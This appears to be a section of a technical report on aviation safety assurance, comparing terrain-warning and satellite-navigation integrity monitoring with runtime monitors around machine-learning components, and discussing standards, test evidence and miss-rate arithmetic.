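The classification also determines how carefully developers have to write the software. The aviation standard DO-178C has five assurance levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. A major failure corresponds to level C. Developers of an airliner's terrain warning have to meet level C because it could fail without the crew noticing. If the crew could always tell when it had failed, and false warnings were impossible, a lower level would be enough.

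Designers also have to keep functions independent. When the FAA (1999) combined the older ground-proximity functions with the new forward-looking ones, it required that a failure of the older functions not disable the new ones. The requirement exempts shared parts such as power supplies and sensors, so one failed sensor can still silence both. For alerts in general, the FAA tells engineers to look for any single failure that disables both a system and its alert. The fuel emergency on the Airbus A340 shows the danger of such a failure.

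Engineers first test the equipment on its own, then in the aircraft. According to EASA's *Appendix A* (2022), they can do most of the installation testing on the ground, including tests of what happens when a sensor fails. Simulators are useful for checking the order of alerts and the pilots' workload.

When a manufacturer's TAWS goes into an aircraft for the first time, the FAA expects a complete set of flight tests. In one, pilots fly level about 500 feet above terrain whose height they know to within about 300 feet, to check whether the caution and the warning come at the right points. The terrain should be at least 15 nautical miles from an airport. Closer to the airport, the pilots may have to fly even lower to trigger an alert, because low flight is normal near a runway.

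In another test, the pilots deliberately fly a dangerously low approach. They start 10 nautical miles from the runway at about 1,500 feet above the ground, less than half the normal height at that distance, and descend at the usual three-degree angle until the alert sounds. If they continued, they would reach the ground about five miles before the runway. This end-to-end test uses a known stimulus to check the airport database, position source, altitude sensors and audible alert together.

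These tests provide little statistical evidence, since three correct alerts in three test flights are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%. Engineers can still rely on the tests because they already know the rule that connects height, speed and distance to the alert. If reviews have shown that the software follows this rule, and the installed system gives the right alert at a few points, engineers can predict its behaviour between those points. The flights mainly check whether the installation matches the design.

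After a change, engineers repeat the tests whose results it could affect. If an aircraft gets a new source of barometric altitude, for example, they retest the functions that use altitude. Part numbers must identify the exact software and hardware configuration, so that a mechanic can tell whether an aircraft has the version that passed. Part numbers help only if someone tests each configuration, as the missing alert on the 737 MAX showed.

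### Nuisance alerts in service

Pilots can still silence a terrain warning system after it has been approved. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* reports that some pilots inhibit the system when they fly below the height at which it normally alerts. If the weather then worsens and they lose track of where they are, they may hit terrain without a warning. The FAA recommended that operators review their training on the inhibit switch.

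Flight recorders should store forward-looking terrain alerts and record when pilots have inhibited the alerting functions. These records don't directly reveal missed alerts, but an airline with recorded positions and altitudes could compare past flights with a terrain map and look for moments when an alert was due but none came.

### Satellite navigation and the limit on silent error

A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) that has the wrong position compares the aircraft with the wrong part of the map. If the TAWS has its own GPS receiver, the FAA requires the receiver to detect position errors beyond a limit that depends on the phase of flight. When the receiver detects such an error, the TAWS should disable the functions that need GPS and notify the crew.

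Satellite navigation goes further than most warning systems, because its requirements set a numerical limit on missed alerts as well as on hardware failures. They rest on four quantities:

- The alert limit is the largest position error that the system may have without alerting the crew.
- The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the moment the error exceeds the alert limit and the alert.
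- The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no alert comes within the time to alert.
- The protection level is the receiver's own calculated limit on its position error. The true error should exceed it unnoticed no more often than the permitted integrity risk.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, sets the values in Annex 10 to its founding convention. A non-precision approach gives pilots lateral guidance towards the runway but no vertical guidance. Its alert limit is 556 metres (0.3 nautical miles), its time to alert is ten seconds, and its integrity risk must not exceed one in 10 million per hour. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots covers about 720 metres in ten seconds, so it can fly that far on a wrong position before the alert counts as late.

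The receiver can't measure its true error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit instead. If the protection level is higher, the receiver alerts the crew that the position can't be guaranteed, even though the position may be correct.

The integrity risk divides into the chance of a fault and the chance of missing it:

integrity risk = fault rate × probability of a missed alert, given a fault.

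The usual analysis for receivers that check the satellites against one another assumes that a satellite in use develops a dangerous fault once in 10,000 hours. To meet the limit of one missed fault in 10 million hours, the receiver may miss at most one such fault in 1,000.

A simplified one-dimensional example shows how the absence of an alert can limit the error in a receiver's position. Suppose the receiver calculates its position once with all satellites and once without satellite A. If only A is faulty, the fault doesn't affect the second position. The receiver alerts when the two positions differ by more than a threshold T. When it doesn't alert, the error in the first position is at most T plus the error in the second.

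If the errors in the second position follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ, only one in 1,000 is more than 3.09σ in a given direction. The protection level against a fault in A is therefore

PL = T + 3.09σ.

Setting T to 5σ keeps false alarms rare. If σ is 60 metres, the protection level is 485 metres and the receiver may stay silent. If a hill blocks one of the other satellites and σ rises to 80 metres, the protection level becomes 647 metres. The receiver then alerts, although nothing is broken, because it could no longer detect a fault in A reliably enough. A real receiver repeats the calculation for each satellite and uses the highest result.

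Silence is therefore unusually informative, because a silent receiver has checked that it would detect a dangerous fault. The learned monitors described earlier only compare a score with a threshold, so they are silent both when they can rule out danger and when they have no useful information.

The promise depends on the shape of the bell curve far from its centre, where large errors are rare. For one type of approach with vertical guidance, ICAO sets a vertical alert limit of 50 metres and an integrity risk of two in 10 million per approach. Receivers that use a network of ground stations multiply the vertical standard deviation by 5.33. If the errors follow the curve, about one in 10 million is larger than the result.

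If the true standard deviation is 20% greater than the assumed one, about nine errors in a million exceed the protection level, 90 times as many as expected. Engineers therefore use a wide curve. They can test it against years of measurements from ground stations whose exact positions they know, so they can always calculate the true error.

### Methods that carry over

Engineers can define the intended function of a learned monitor as precisely as that of a terrain warning. For example, a braking monitor that uses a neural network should alert 31 metres before a stopped lorry when the vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second. Engineers can state and test this requirement without describing what a lorry looks like in a camera image.

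The search for single failures that disable both the controller and its monitor can also carry over. For learned components, it has to cover shared training data and labels as well as shared power supplies and sensors.

End-to-end tests are just as useful for finding broken connections and wrong settings in a system with a learned component, but a few tests provide little evidence about how it will behave in other situations. A terrain warning that alerts correctly 500 feet above one hill will normally do so above another hill of the same shape, because the software uses only the numbers in its rule. A neural network that detects a red lorry, by contrast, may miss a white one against a bright sky.

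Configuration control needs to cover more items for a learned monitor. Its label should identify the network's weights, the alert threshold, the software that prepares the images and the version of the controller it supervises. Retraining a network can change its response to any input, whereas a new altitude source affects only the functions that use altitude. After retraining, engineers therefore have to repeat all the tests, and if they retrained the controller, they also have to collect new demands.

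### Assumptions that often fail

Nobody has an error model for camera-based perception comparable to the one for satellite navigation. Suppose a network estimates distances on 10,000 test images, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the errors followed a bell curve, one above 5.33 metres would occur about once in 10 million images. But if the network also mistakes a pale trailer for sky in one image in 10,000 and is then wrong by 50 metres, errors above 5.33 metres are about 1,000 times as common as the curve predicts, and there is a 37% chance that the test images include none of these mistakes.

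If a network makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 hours, its monitor must miss no more than one in 100,000 of those mistakes to match the satellite receiver's integrity risk. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the monitor would have to catch about 300,000 independent mistakes without a miss. The calibration method from *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* would still need about 100,000 examples of mistakes, even if the target miss rate is zero and conditions never change, because its bound on the miss rate includes the term 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of examples.

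Complete requirements are hardest to write for the tasks where learned components would help most. In *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) give perception in poor visibility as an example of a problem conventional engineering cannot readily solve. If engineers could list every way a runway might look in fog, they could probably write an ordinary program to find the runway. Without that list, they can't verify that a monitor will "always detect" a wrong answer.

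Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes a more modest aim, which is for engineers to find a model's limits, identify the situations in which its confidence decreases, and show that these limits don't create unacceptable risks. This is feasible for known conditions such as rain or low sun, but it doesn't help when the network makes a mistake with high confidence in good weather.

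The monitored system may also change. A terrain database needs updates, but the terrain itself and an aircraft's climb performance change little. Retraining a controller, however, can suddenly create new kinds of hazards. In the driving simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, an unchanged monitor lost coverage after the controller was retrained.

### Standards for monitors around learned functions

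ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, applies the Simplex idea to aircraft. The first edition, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft in general. Developers may use a complex function that they can't assure by the usual methods, as long as the monitor, the switch and the fallback are assured to the level the danger requires.

This division makes the monitor's silent failure critical. The principle in the FAA's circular applies here too: if a mistake by the network would be catastrophic without an alert, the combination of the mistake and the missing alert must be extremely improbable. The FAA's rule on latent failures adds limits if the monitor could stay broken for more than one flight without anyone noticing.

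The 2024 edition of EASA's machine learning guidance asked developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions they designed the system for, and whether outputs stay within expected performance. Both checks are worthwhile, but a network can also make mistakes on familiar inputs, and those mistakes may look like normal output. Developers would still need to measure how many dangerous mistakes the checks miss.

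The guidance is not yet a complete set of binding rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency's first proposal for AI rules was still awaiting responses to comments in September 2026. A second proposal will cover individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its guidance to reinforcement learning and to the most autonomous of its three categories of AI.

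The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing ARP6983, also called ED-324, a process for developing and approving aviation products that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, listed 31 December 2026. Manufacturers who follow the 2025 draft should expect changes in the final text.

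### Trials with aircraft

Several trials have put monitors around learned functions in aircraft, but they provide little evidence about missed alerts. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network for taxiing with several different monitors around it, in an arrangement based on F3269. The system stayed safe despite defects in the network. This showed that the monitors could catch those defects, but did not measure how often they would miss others.

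*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* also used taxiing, in a photorealistic simulator. Its monitor had to detect when the learned perception system was no longer accurate enough for the controller. The 6% limit on misses from the earlier example is 60 times the rate allowed for a satellite receiver, even though it assumes that conditions don't change.

Learned controllers have also flown a real fighter aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. The US defence research agency DARPA tested them on it in 2022 and 2023, in a programme that included mock dogfights. Pilots on board could switch the controllers off, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the controllers, but it gives no miss rate for the pilots as monitors, because the reported result includes no cases where they needed to switch the controllers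 off.

### Whether a simple monitor makes approval possible

Supporters of runtime assurance can point out that aviation already uses monitors around pilots, whose decisions nobody can verify the way engineers verify code. Regulators approve a terrain warning without a mathematical model of those decisions, because the warning depends only on the aircraft's position, the terrain and how quickly the aircraft can climb. A similar monitor around a neural network could be ordinary software with complete requirements, which engineers could test with familiar methods. It might even qualify as "possibly perfect" in Littlewood and Rushby's sense.

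The objection is that safety then depends much more on the monitor. Regulators classify the silent loss of a terrain warning as major rather than catastrophic, and the warning is a back-up for trained pilots who rarely need it. An unverified network might need its monitor far more often.

Suppose a network makes one mistake per 1,000 flight hours that would destroy the aircraft unless an alert is given. Its monitor meets the limit for terrain warnings, with one hidden failure per 10,000 hours, and a test every ten hours finds any failure. The monitor is out of action 0.05% of the time, which leads to one accident per two million hours. That rate is 500 times the limit for catastrophes, even if a working monitor never misses a danger.

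To meet the limit, the monitor could fail on no more than one in a million of the network's mistakes, whether it had stopped working or simply missed the danger. Testing could support this only if the monitor handled about three million independent demands without a miss. The developers would need a proof that covers the monitor's rule, software and sensors, and the fallback would have to work almost every time. Proving all of this may still be easier than proving the network safe, but only for dangers that a simple rule can describe. Flying too close to terrain is such a danger, but misidentifying a runway in fog from a camera image is not.

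The same monitor could be good enough where mistakes are less serious. If a missed alert would significantly reduce safety margins but do nothing worse, the limit is one in 100,000 hours, and a rate of one in two million is well below it. Developers can therefore start with uses in which the aircraft moves slowly and can stop, such as taxiing on an empty taxiway. They can also reduce the number of demands on the monitor by improving the network, as long as they check that the monitor can detect the remaining mistakes.
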